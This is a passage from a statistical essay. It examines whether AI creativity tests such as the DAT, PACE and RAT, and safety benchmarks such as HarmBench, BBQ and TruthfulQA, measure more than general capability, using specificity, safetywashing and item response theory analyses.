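Unfortunately, these models need far more data than most studies of AI have. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated the sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation when the confounder is strong:

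| True partial correlation | Perfect control | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | well over 10,000 |

With as few models as Schapiro and colleagues had, a latent-variable analysis would usually be inconclusive. The Open LLM Leaderboard has thousands of models but no creative writing benchmark. A latent-variable analysis is also valid only if the model's structure is right, including which benchmarks share something besides *G*.

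Sensitivity analysis is more practical for small pools. The researcher tries a range of values for the proxy's reliability instead of estimating it, and reports where the conclusion changes. Westfall and Yarkoni did this for self-reported drug use. The two questionnaires' measures of agreeableness predicted drug use separately only if their reliability was at least 0.92. Their actual reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79, so the data did not support a claim of separate prediction.

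When specificity is calculated with one proxy, the conclusion changes if the proxy's loading is √(*aR*/*v*) or lower, because the proxy's imperfection could then explain the whole remaining correlation. This threshold is about 0.94 for the Remote Associates Test, the word test with a validity of 0.62 and a specificity of 0.15 for Arena's creative-writing rating. MMLU-Pro's loading could easily be 0.94 or lower, so the specificity of 0.15 may be entirely due to capability that MMLU-Pro doesn't measure.

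For PACE, the loading would have to be about 0.85. But if MMLU-Pro and the target had only *G* in common, the loading couldn't be lower than their correlation, which is 0.87. So on these figures, an imperfect proxy can't fully explain PACE's specificity. The margin is small, though, and the validities and specificities come from somewhat different sets of models. If PACE's true specificity were 0.30, which is well within sampling error, a loading of 0.89 would be enough to explain it.

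## Creativity tests given to language models

PACE is one of four word tests that Schapiro and colleagues gave to their 55 language models. Running all four on every model cost about $150, which helps explain why such tests are popular. Some researchers have used the scores to argue that models are either more or less creative than people. But even in people, the evidence that the tests are valid is modest. Scores on the Divergent Association Task correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on the Alternative Uses Test, in which people think up unusual uses for everyday objects. Alternative Uses scores correlate at only about 0.2 with people's self-reported creative achievements.

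### The four word tests

| Test | Task | Part of a sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent Association Task (DAT) | Name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible | ocean, mathematics, hammer, justice |
| Conditional DAT (CDAT) | The same, but every noun must relate to a cue word, here "rock" | stone, guitar, geology, cradle |
| PACE | Start from a seed word and build chains in which each word follows from the last | rock, stone, pebble, beach |
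| Remote Associates Test (RAT) | Find the one word that goes with "cream", "skate" and "water" | ice |

The first three depend on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. The DAT score is the average distance between all pairs of words in an answer, multiplied by 100. The RAT needs no embeddings because each of its 30 items has one correct answer.

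*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026), which introduced the CDAT, argues that the DAT mainly measures novelty, whereas most psychologists also expect a creative idea to suit its purpose. The CDAT therefore has novelty, appropriateness and overall scores, so the four tests produce six scores per model.

A program can do very well on the DAT without any creativity. Schapiro and colleagues wrote one that starts from a random noun and keeps adding whichever noun is furthest, on average, from those already chosen. It averages 94.1, while the language models average 81.1 and people 78.4. The DAT may still be useful for language models, since they may not choose words this way, but a high score needs other evidence to support it. On the RAT, a model can remember an answer such as "ice" instead of making the association. *CREATE* (2026), which proposes a new test of associative creativity, points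 out that models have often seen the standard creativity test items during training.

### The seven target benchmarks

| Target benchmark | What models do | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Arena creative writing | Answer users' writing requests, and users vote | 0.87 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | Respond to 32 difficult writing prompts, and Claude Sonnet compares the results | 0.77 |
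| Mazur Creative Writing | Write short stories with required elements, and several models grade them | 0.47 |
| Hivemind | Answer the same open-ended question many times | −0.59 |
| NoveltyBench | Much the same, with credit for quality as well as variety | −0.32 |
| Kombine | Combine unrelated concepts into new ones | 0.61 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Propose a research idea from one keyword | 0.18 |

The capability proxy was MMLU-Pro, and the last column shows how much the capability effect to be removed differs across targets. Stronger models write better by all three measures, but they also repeat themselves more.

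### Which tests predict creative writing

These are the most important results for creative writing:

| Test | Target benchmark | Validity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT | Arena | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| PACE | Arena | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| DAT | Arena | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| DAT | Mazur | 0.61 | 0.68 |

With EQ-Bench as the target, the DAT has a specificity of 0.53. All three of its specificities for creative writing are significant. The RAT correlates significantly with the writing benchmarks, but not after MMLU-Pro is regressed out of them. Schapiro and colleagues conclude that the DAT is the best predictor of creative writing and that the RAT is "effectively a capability proxy". They also conclude that no single test predicts all kinds of creative work well.

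On Arena, PACE beats the DAT by a wide margin on validity but only slightly on specificity. The DAT's advantage is that it does well on all three writing benchmarks.

The RAT was also at a disadvantage because it had only 30 items. On a test this short, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Several models in the pool score between 60% and 83%, so chance could easily change their order. This noise weakens any correlation with the RAT, including its specificity.

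### One creative answer or many different answers

None of the tests significantly predicts output diversity, which Hivemind and NoveltyBench measure. Schapiro and colleagues explain this by distinguishing point creativity, the ability to produce one answer that connects distant concepts, from distributional creativity, the ability to produce different answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. They call high point creativity combined with low distributional creativity "jagged creativity".

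GPT-5.4 is the clearest example of a high-scoring model that repeats itself. It has the highest DAT score of the 55 models, but "quasar" appears in 39 of its 40 answers at the standard sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). When the temperature is raised to 2, the word appears in all 40. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranks fifth, includes "justice" in every answer. Command R+, an older model from Cohere, ranks 14th, but its 40 answers contain 351 different words out of a possible 400, compared with 98 for GPT-5.4.

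The Divergent Association Task (DAT) measures the distances between words within each answer and then averages over answers, so a model can give the same ten words every time without lowering its score. Llama 3.2 3B nearly does this, using only 13 different words across its 40 answers. It scores 84.0, which is above average for the pool.

Other studies have found the same kind of repetition. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), which tries to make models more creative by altering their weights, a quarter of the unaltered models' DAT words came from their ten most frequent words. "Quasar" was among the 30 most frequent words in all three model families tested. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the source of the Hivemind benchmark, notes that models' creative writing tends to be similar even when the individual pieces score highly for creativity. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on output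 diversity, also distinguishes repetition within one model from similarity between different models. Schapiro and colleagues' two diversity benchmarks cover only repetition within one model.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to be one cause of the low variety in models' answers. Schapiro and colleagues gave the Divergent Association Task (DAT) to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The number of different words fell in every pair, from 296 to 97 on average (paired *t*-test, *p* = 0.03). The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but this rise is uncertain because one of the five scores fell and the same test gives *p* = 0.19. The results therefore don't clearly show that variety and DAT scores can move in opposite directions.

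The absence of a significant correlation with diversity is weaker evidence than these examples. An earlier version of the study reported that the CDAT had a validity of 0.63 and a specificity of 0.60 with NoveltyBench as the target, neither of them significant. A correlation of 0.63 is significant with 11 models, so that pair can't have been tested on more than ten. The earlier version called the CDAT the best predictor of this kind of creativity, while the current one emphasises that no test predicts it significantly. With so few models, neither statement is strong evidence of how well the tests predict diversity.

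### How uncertain the specificities are

The specificities rest on about 40 models for Arena's creative-writing rating and about 18 for the smallest targets. We can get an approximate 95% interval with Fisher's transformation, which stretches the correlation scale so that the sampling error is nearly normal. The ends of the interval are

tanh(artanh *s* ± 1.96 / √(*n* − 3 − *k*))

With 40 models (*n*) and one proxy (*k*), the interval for the RAT's specificity of 0.15 runs from −0.17 to 0.44. For the DAT's 0.39, it runs from 0.09 to 0.63.

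The interval for the RAT's specificity includes zero, but also values that would make the RAT a respectable test. A noisy copy of the Arena rating with the RAT's validity of 0.62 would have a specificity of only 0.31, well inside that interval. The data therefore can't distinguish a test of general capability alone from an imprecise measure of the target. The RAT's specificity is not significant, but 40 models are too few to show that the test is "effectively a capability proxy."

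One result is significant and the other isn't, but that doesn't show that the DAT is more specific than the RAT. The difference between their specificities needs its own test. The two specificities aren't independent, because they come from the same models and use the same residuals. Williams' *t* is a standard test for comparing two correlations that share a variable. It also requires the correlation between the DAT and the RAT, because if scores on the two rise and fall together, much of the sampling error cancels out when we subtract one specificity from the other.

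| Correlation between the DAT and the RAT | *t* for the difference of 0.24 | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 2.08 | 0.04 |

The DAT correlates with MMLU-Pro at about 0.34 and the RAT at about 0.63. The difference between these correlations is statistically significant only if the two tests correlate with each other at about 0.7 or more. This seems unlikely, since their correlations with MMLU-Pro would by themselves produce a correlation of only about 0.2. If the tests correlate at 0.3, it would take roughly 180 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

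Small pools also inflate the estimates that reach significance. Suppose a test's true specificity is 0.30. It would be significant in a little less than half of studies with 40 models, and in only about a fifth of studies with 18. With 18 models, an estimate has to reach 0.48 to be significant, so every significant estimate would be far too high. The DAT's specificity of 0.68 for Mazur Creative Writing comes from a pool of about this size, and its interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.87. The true value is probably positive, but I would expect a larger pool to give a lower estimate.

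Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that several benchmarks cover fewer than 25 of their models. They write that readers should interpret validity and specificity cautiously in those cases, and that wider coverage would make the correlations more reliable. They used an old snapshot of the Mazur leaderboard because later ones had scores for at most ten of their models. They also point out that they tested only instruction-tuned models, so the results may not apply to base models.

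### Forty-two chances to find something

Six test scores and seven target benchmarks make 42 specificities. Six of these are significant at the 5% level, including all three of the DAT's for creative writing and PACE's for the Arena rating. Schapiro and colleagues don't correct for the number of comparisons. If every true specificity were zero, we would still expect about two significant results. Six or more would occur only about 2% of the time if the 42 results were independent, so at least one of the six is probably real. But that 2% is probably too low, because the results are far from independent. The three CDAT scores come from the same answers, and the three writing benchmarks rank models similarly, so one chance pattern can produce several significant results.

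The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0012. The DAT's *p*-values are roughly 0.014 for Arena, 0.005 for EQ-Bench and 0.003 for Mazur, so none would pass. PACE's *p*-value for Arena is about 0.010 with Schapiro and colleagues' formula, but about 0.001 with the standard formula for a semi-partial correlation. The lower value would be right at the threshold and would make PACE's result better supported than any of the DAT's three.

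The Bonferroni correction is strict when results overlap this much. If Schapiro and colleagues had said beforehand that they would test only whether the DAT predicts creative writing, the threshold for three comparisons would have been 0.017, and all three results would have passed. The right correction depends on what they planned to test, which is a good reason to write down the plan before running the tests.

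The choice of embedding adds further comparisons. The main results for the DAT, CDAT and PACE average the scores from three embeddings (GloVe, FastText and Sentence-BERT). The psychologists who devised the DAT used GloVe, and with GloVe alone, only the Mazur result remains significant among the DAT's three writing results. All three remain significant with FastText or Sentence-BERT alone. Averaging is defensible because it reduces the influence of any one embedding's quirks, but the DAT's original scoring gives significant evidence of specificity for only one writing benchmark, from about 18 models.

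An earlier version of the study by Schapiro and colleagues included a test that the current version leaves out, the Divergent Remote Association Test. They designed it to predict how well models generate scientific ideas, after finding that none of the existing tests did. It asks for ten nouns that differ from each other but relate metaphorically to several anchor words. With LiveIdeaBench as the target and 21 models, it had a validity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.52, both significant. They tried two, three and four anchors, drawn either from scientific terms or from a general vocabulary. Of these six combinations, only the one with four scientific anchors gave significant results on both criteria. Scientific anchors may suit LiveIdeaBench because it is about science, but choosing a design by its correlation across 21 models and then reporting the same correlation will tend to overstate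 how well the design works. Trying the chosen design on new models would test this.

### What changes with a second proxy

The earlier version also used a second capability proxy. It regressed each target on MMLU-Pro and on Arena's overall rating together. These were the results, with validity first and specificity second:

| Target benchmark | DAT | CDAT | PACE | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena creative writing | 0.51, 0.05 | −0.04, 0.22 | 0.79, 0.11 | 0.76, −0.02 |
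| EQ-Bench | 0.71, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.03 | 0.73, 0.21 | 0.57, −0.04 |
| Mazur | 0.66, 0.49 | 0.10, 0.43 | 0.75, 0.14 | 0.50, 0.07 |
| Hivemind | 0.11, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.10 | −0.23, 0.33 | −0.55, 0.05 |
| NoveltyBench | −0.21, −0.20 | 0.63, 0.60 | −0.20, 0.00 | −0.30, −0.05 |
| LiveIdeaBench | 0.22, 0.28 | 0.02, 0.34 | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.10 |

The second proxy reduced the DAT's specificity for Arena's creative-writing rating from 0.39 to 0.05, and PACE's from 0.41 to 0.11. On this evidence, Schapiro and colleagues described PACE as "mostly a capability proxy", a description that the current version applies only to the RAT. Only two specificities in the table are significant, the DAT's for EQ-Bench and Mazur. The earlier version had 36 specificities, including those for the two separate CDAT scores, so chance alone would produce about two significant results.

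I think the single proxy, MMLU-Pro, is the better control for Arena. Arena's overall and creative-writing ratings correlate at 0.98. They come from the same website and the same voters, and votes on creative writing count towards the overall rating. Controlling for the overall rating leaves about 4% of the variance in creative writing, much of which may be chance. But MMLU-Pro is an exam, so controlling for it probably removes too little general capability, missing whatever people notice in conversation. The DAT's true specificity for Arena could therefore lie anywhere between the two figures. Its results for EQ-Bench and Mazur are more convincing because they remain significant under both controls.

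Over-control is a particular risk with creativity. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) measures creativity by how models perform on rare kinds of input. It points out that creative work must be good as well as new, and that its quality depends partly on language, reasoning and following instructions. By this argument, the RAT could have low specificity and still measure something that creative writing needs.

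### Models from the same family

All the intervals and *p*-values above are calculated as if related models were independent. But companies build new models from old ones, train them on much of the same data and reuse their methods, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, are not independent observations of how word association relates to writing.

The models' published scores show how much a shared developer could matter. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both get 87% on MMLU-Pro, but their creative-writing ratings on Arena are 1462 and 1376. If we fit a line that predicts the Arena rating from MMLU-Pro, the seven Claude models average about 40 points above it, with only one below it, by two points. The three Qwen models average nearly 50 points below it. Differences between developers account for roughly 40% of the variance in the residuals. Anthropic's models may have had better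 training for writing. If they also happened to do well on a word test for some unrelated reason, the study would count that one coincidence seven times.

If models come in groups of *m*, and differences between groups account for a share *p* of the variance in the test scores and *q* of the variance in the residuals, the sampling variance of the correlation between scores and residuals grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)*pq*. If 40 models formed eight groups of five and both shares were 0.4, the factor would be 1.64, and the 40 models would carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. The interval for the DAT's specificity of 0.39 would then widen to between −0.03 and 0.69, which includes zero.

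Direct evidence that related models behave alike comes from other kinds of test. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, selected grammar questions that had fooled a panel of five models, which could be unfair to the panel's relatives if models in the same family share weaknesses. To check this, *M-GATE* rescored each family on only the questions that had fooled at least two panel models from other families. Meta's models gained 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and those of DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07. For Meta and DeepSeek, whose panel models were also on the leaderboard, the gain remained when those models were left out, so their relatives shared their weaknesses.

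The correlation between a base model and its instruction-tuned version varies. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports 0.65 for Llama 3 8B, 0.53 for Mistral 7B and 0.44 for Gemma 7B. Pairs of models with the same base tend to correlate more than other pairs, but the two ranges overlap.

One remedy is to resample by family, which statisticians call a cluster bootstrap:

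1. Sort the models into families.
2. Draw families at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original pool. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
3. Include every model from each family drawn, refit the regression on the capability proxy and recalculate specificity.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If a specificity depends on the seven Claude models, it will drop whenever a draw leaves them out, and the interval will be wide. Resampling individual models would miss this, because nearly every draw would include some of the seven. To compare two tests, we calculate both specificities in every draw and record the difference, which also accounts for the correlation between the tests.

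The method tends to produce intervals that are too narrow when there are few families, and Schapiro and colleagues' pool came from only ten developers. It therefore helps to also leave out one family at a time, as Thellmann and colleagues did.

Deciding what counts as a family can also be difficult. Schapiro and colleagues list Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B under NVIDIA, but NVIDIA made it from one of Meta's models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) treats models as dependent if one descends from the other or both descend from the same base, and detects this from their weights. For example, it finds that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, is not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. This approach can't be used on most of the strongest models because their weights are secret. Tieman and Markou describe an alternative called PhyloLM, which infers ancestry from outputs. It treats each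 prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the model's continuation as the variant of that gene, and measures the genetic distance between models.

### A larger pool and a different kind of evidence

Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *AGC-Bench*, avoid some of these problems by testing more models on many more tasks. They ran 83 models on 67 existing creativity datasets, covering brainstorming, problem solving, science, stories, figurative language and humour. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance across these six areas. The overall score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with MMLU-Pro across 57 models, and 0.55 with a test of reasoning by analogy across 82 models. They found no significant difference between these two correlations using Williams' *t*.

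Beaty and colleagues conclude that models have a general creative ability that is related to intelligence but separable from it. A general creative ability can be consistent with Schapiro and colleagues' finding that no test predicts every kind of creative work, because the word tests failed on variety across repeated answers, which is not one of the six areas. We would also expect a single strong factor if general capability raised all six scores, since ordinary benchmarks produce one nearly as strong. Beaty and colleagues still found a single factor after they adjusted the scores for performance on the analogy test, but adjusting for one narrow reasoning test is unlikely to remove all of general capability.

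The experiments that compared each model with itself are more informative because differences in capability between models can't explain their results. In one, 18 models did five tasks under two instructions, "be creative" and "be effective", and their answers were scored for novelty and diversity. The instruction to be creative raised the scores by 1.40 standard deviations of the differences between the two conditions. Turning on extended reasoning in ten other models raised them by only 0.34. However, the instruction to be creative may have told the models to do what the scoring rewards, such as choosing more unusual words. Almost all the answers passed a check that they were valid responses to the task, but that check did not establish that the more novel answers were better.

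## Safety benchmarks and capability

A creativity test that tracks only general capability mostly misleads researchers, but a safety test with the same fault can also mislead customers and regulators. Its scores rise whenever a company trains a stronger model, so the company can present that model as safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this practice "safetywashing", which is also the title of their paper.

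One of their examples is BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous half, the text doesn't say who did what, and a biased model relies on a stereotype. In its disambiguated half, the text gives the answer, so a model mostly needs to read carefully. BBQ's creators intended the disambiguated half as a comparison for the ambiguous one, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has used it as a safety metric.

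They also conclude that safety researchers should work on the problems that larger models won't solve, because if a benchmark captures a real safety property and its scores rise with capability, stronger models will improve on that property anyway.

### Correlating safety scores with a capability score

Ren and colleagues started with the scores of 26 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 12 capability benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and BBH. Their capability score is the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, after reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. These are some of the results:

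| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.787 |
| BBQ, disambiguated half | Finding the answer in the text | 0.768 |
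| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.332 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Not complying with harmful requests | −0.182 |
| BBQ, ambiguous half | Not relying on stereotypes | −0.373 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.875 |

The 12 capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. A thirteenth benchmark of the same kind would correlate with the capability score at about 0.675 / √((1 + 11 × 0.675)/12), or 0.81. This is higher than 0.675 because the score combines all 12 benchmarks and contains less noise than any one of them. MT-Bench correlated with the score at 0.787, almost as strongly as another capability benchmark would. Chatbot Arena's overall rating, which Ren and colleagues also count as a measure of alignment with human preferences, had a lower correlation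 of 0.621.

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low. With 26 models, a correlation of exactly 0.40 has a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.68, so benchmarks near the threshold could belong on either side. The threshold also counts every negative correlation as low, however strong it is. This makes sense for detecting safetywashing, since no company will advertise a score that falls as its models improve. But WMDP is almost as strongly correlated with capability as QuALITY, in the negative direction, because it is an exam with its score reversed.

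A correlation with capability also doesn't show how much a benchmark's scores rise. The commenter nostalgebraist raised this point on the forum LessWrong, where adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) had summarised the study in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. If the strongest and weakest models differ by only two points, nobody will announce a breakthrough, even if the scores correlate perfectly with capability. adamk agreed that the variance of the scores across models was a more natural way to make this argument than the regression slope in one of the study's diagrams.

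### When the scoring rule rewards accuracy

Some safety scores depend partly on capability because of how they are calculated. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better.

Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. The difference comes entirely from accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores, reversed so higher was better, correlated at 0.955 with accuracy on MMLU, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.201.

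Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar contrast in R-Judge, which shows a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each is unsafe. R-Judge's official metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Over 20 models, F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, even though it came from the same answers. (Wang and colleagues call this share "specificity", in the medical sense.)

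Another fault of F1 is that always answering "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Safety and capability are harder to separate when a test counts failure as safety. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent completes, and Wang and colleagues' safety score is 1 minus that fraction. A model can therefore score well either by refusing or by trying and failing. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores on GPQA, has the highest safety score of the 18 models, 0.89. Its score may be high partly because it fails at harmful tasks it attempts.

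### Capability correlation and specificity

Ren and colleagues' capability correlation is the quantity *a* in the formula for specificity, the correlation between the test and the capability proxy. It involves no target benchmark. Specificity also depends on the test's validity, *v*, and the target's capability loading, *R*, so the same capability correlation is compatible with very different specificities:

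| Test's correlation with capability (*a*) | Validity (*v*) | Capability loading of the target (*R*) | Specificity (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.00 |

Ren and colleagues would classify the first test as highly correlated with capability, which they take as a sign that a benchmark probably measures capability rather than a distinct safety attribute. But capability accounts for only 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of this test's validity of 0.90. Among equally capable models, the test would still predict the target very well, with a partial correlation of 0.79. A company could use the test for safetywashing because its scores rise with capability, but an auditor comparing models of similar capability could use it to find the safer one.

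The last test easily passes Ren and colleagues' threshold yet has no specificity. They acknowledge that a low correlation "does not necessarily speak to the quality of the benchmark."

Low correlations in newer work need the same caution. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' propensity for dangerous behaviour when they work as agents, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Arena ratings. It concludes that capability is largely decoupled from safety propensity. One benefit is that a developer couldn't easily raise the safety score just by making a model more capable. However, the low correlation doesn't show whether the score predicts dangerous behaviour outside the benchmark.

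### Finding a target for safety

To calculate specificity for a safety benchmark, we need a better-established measure of safety as the target. For creative writing, that target is human votes. The natural equivalent for safety would be harm in real use, but serious harm is rare and hard to attribute to a model's disposition, so researchers usually use another benchmark.

Wang and colleagues came closest to the calculation described here. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks, using the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA scores as a proxy for capability. One of their targets was StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, which they wrapped in three templates designed to get around a model's safeguards. After they removed the effect of capability from both sets of scores, AgentHarm and StrongREJECT had a rank correlation of 0.72 across 19 models.

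This is strong evidence that AgentHarm measures more than exam skill, although the size of the relation is uncertain (resampling by developer gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97). But both benchmarks measure whether models comply with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues treat the result as evidence about harmful compliance, not safety in general.

They also checked whether safety scores predict ordinary competence, measured by success on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service tasks. The capability proxy correlated with success at 0.60. None of the three safety benchmarks they could test had a significant partial correlation with success, and the largest was 0.23 in absolute value. However, with so few models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it can't rule out a moderate relation.

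### Item response theory

The studies above correlate whole-benchmark scores, which can hide differences between the questions. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, works with individual answers. In its two-parameter form, which Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply to safety benchmarks, the probability that a model passes a question is

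σ(α(θ − *D*))

where θ is the model's ability, *D* is the question's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The S-shaped function σ is the one that Ho and colleagues used for their capability index. They fitted the curve to whole benchmarks, while item response theory fits it to single questions.

If a question's discrimination, α, is 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance of passing, and one whose ability is one unit below it has a 12% chance. If α is 0.5, those chances are 62% and 38%, so we learn much less about the model from its answer. A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of which models passed which questions, and a question that every model passes adds nothing to the estimates of ability.

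The multidimensional version gives each model several abilities and each question a separate discrimination for each ability. A reading question about a harmful topic, for example, might depend on both reasoning and willingness to refuse. Researchers don't need to specify in advance which abilities each question measures. They find the smallest number of abilities that can reproduce the pattern of passes and failures, then name each ability by looking at the questions that depend on it.

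### BenchMIRT and the case of BBQ

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, applies the multidimensional version to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. The method found two main dimensions without information about which benchmarks were which, and Ai2 identifies these dimensions as safety and general reasoning. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

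This improves on Ren and colleagues' approach because it estimates a safety dimension as well as a capability dimension. Here are some benchmarks' correlations with both:

| Benchmark | Correlation with general reasoning | Size of correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.32 |
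| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.21 |

(The last column omits signs because the direction of an estimated dimension is arbitrary. Ai2 lists HarmBench at −0.90 but explains that strong performance on such benchmarks goes with safety.)

These figures give a rough estimate of specificity, with the safety dimension as the target and the reasoning dimension as the proxy. MMLU-Pro is almost identical to the reasoning dimension, and its correlation with safety is only 0.21 in absolute value, so *R* must be small. Specificity is therefore close to validity, at about 0.9 for HarmBench and about zero for BBQ. HarmBench's figure is somewhat inflated because its questions helped to define the safety dimension.

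BBQ's result fits the findings of *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety tests for small language models, in which BBQ accuracy increased with model size more consistently than scores on the other safety tests. To illustrate why, Ai2 cites a BBQ question about a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber. A model has to keep track of the two people before any bias about old age can affect its answer, so a low score may reflect poor reasoning.

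BBQ may still measure bias. Most of the safety benchmarks in BenchMIRT test whether a model refuses harmful requests or resists attempts to get around its safeguards, so the safety dimension mostly reflects refusal. There is no obvious reason why a model that refuses to write a phishing email should also avoid stereotypes about old people. Reasoning explains 72% of the variance in BBQ scores, and some of the other 28% could reflect bias. To find out, we would need to use a different measure of bias as the target.

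Ai2 also reports a single figure for BBQ, while Ren and colleagues found that its two halves behave in opposite ways. Averaging them can hide the result on the ambiguous half, which is the one that matters for bias research, so it is better to report that half separately.

### Several kinds of safety

HarmBench also mixes direct harmful requests, harmful requests with added context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text such as song lyrics. Ai2 found that the copyright requests were much less aligned with safety than the others. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) reports a similar result for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard.

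Stewart and colleagues compared item response models by how well they predicted held-out answers. The best model with one ability gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 72% (the geometric mean, from a log-loss of 0.322). A model with separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright requests raised this to 77%. The direct and contextual abilities correlated at 0.785, but the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a song depends mostly on whether the language model memorised it.

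Mixing the three kinds of request can also create apparent differences between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall refusal ability, the two groups still performed differently on 13 of 398 questions. Matching them separately on each kind of request left only one such question. The overall score may have hidden different strengths, but the groups, of 21 and 11 models, are too small to rule out real differences on particular topics.

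Three other refusal tests on the same leaderboard had average pass rates of 92% to 94%, which leaves little variation to analyse. Low correlations between such tests and capability would be nearly meaningless, because a test that almost every model passes can't correlate strongly with much else. ToxiGen has the same problem in BenchMIRT, where its average score is 92%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give the clearest evidence against the idea that safety is a single ability. They tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and analysed the 134 with complete scores. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%. They interpret the three as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

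Some of the benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and it correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal. A model that refuses everything would excel on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but fail OR-Bench-Hard. Averaging the three into one safety score would hide this difference, and the average might not correlate with capability only because their opposite correlations with capability cancel out.

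BenchMIRT's single safety dimension therefore depends on its choice of benchmarks, as Ai2 acknowledges. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study includes no capability benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much each factor reflects general capability. The truthfulness factor probably reflects it the most, since Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.812 between general capability and scores on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. But when models wrote their own answers and GPT-4o judged only whether they were true, the correlation was 0.328. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true, so a weak model can score well by avoiding the question.

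### How far to trust the estimates

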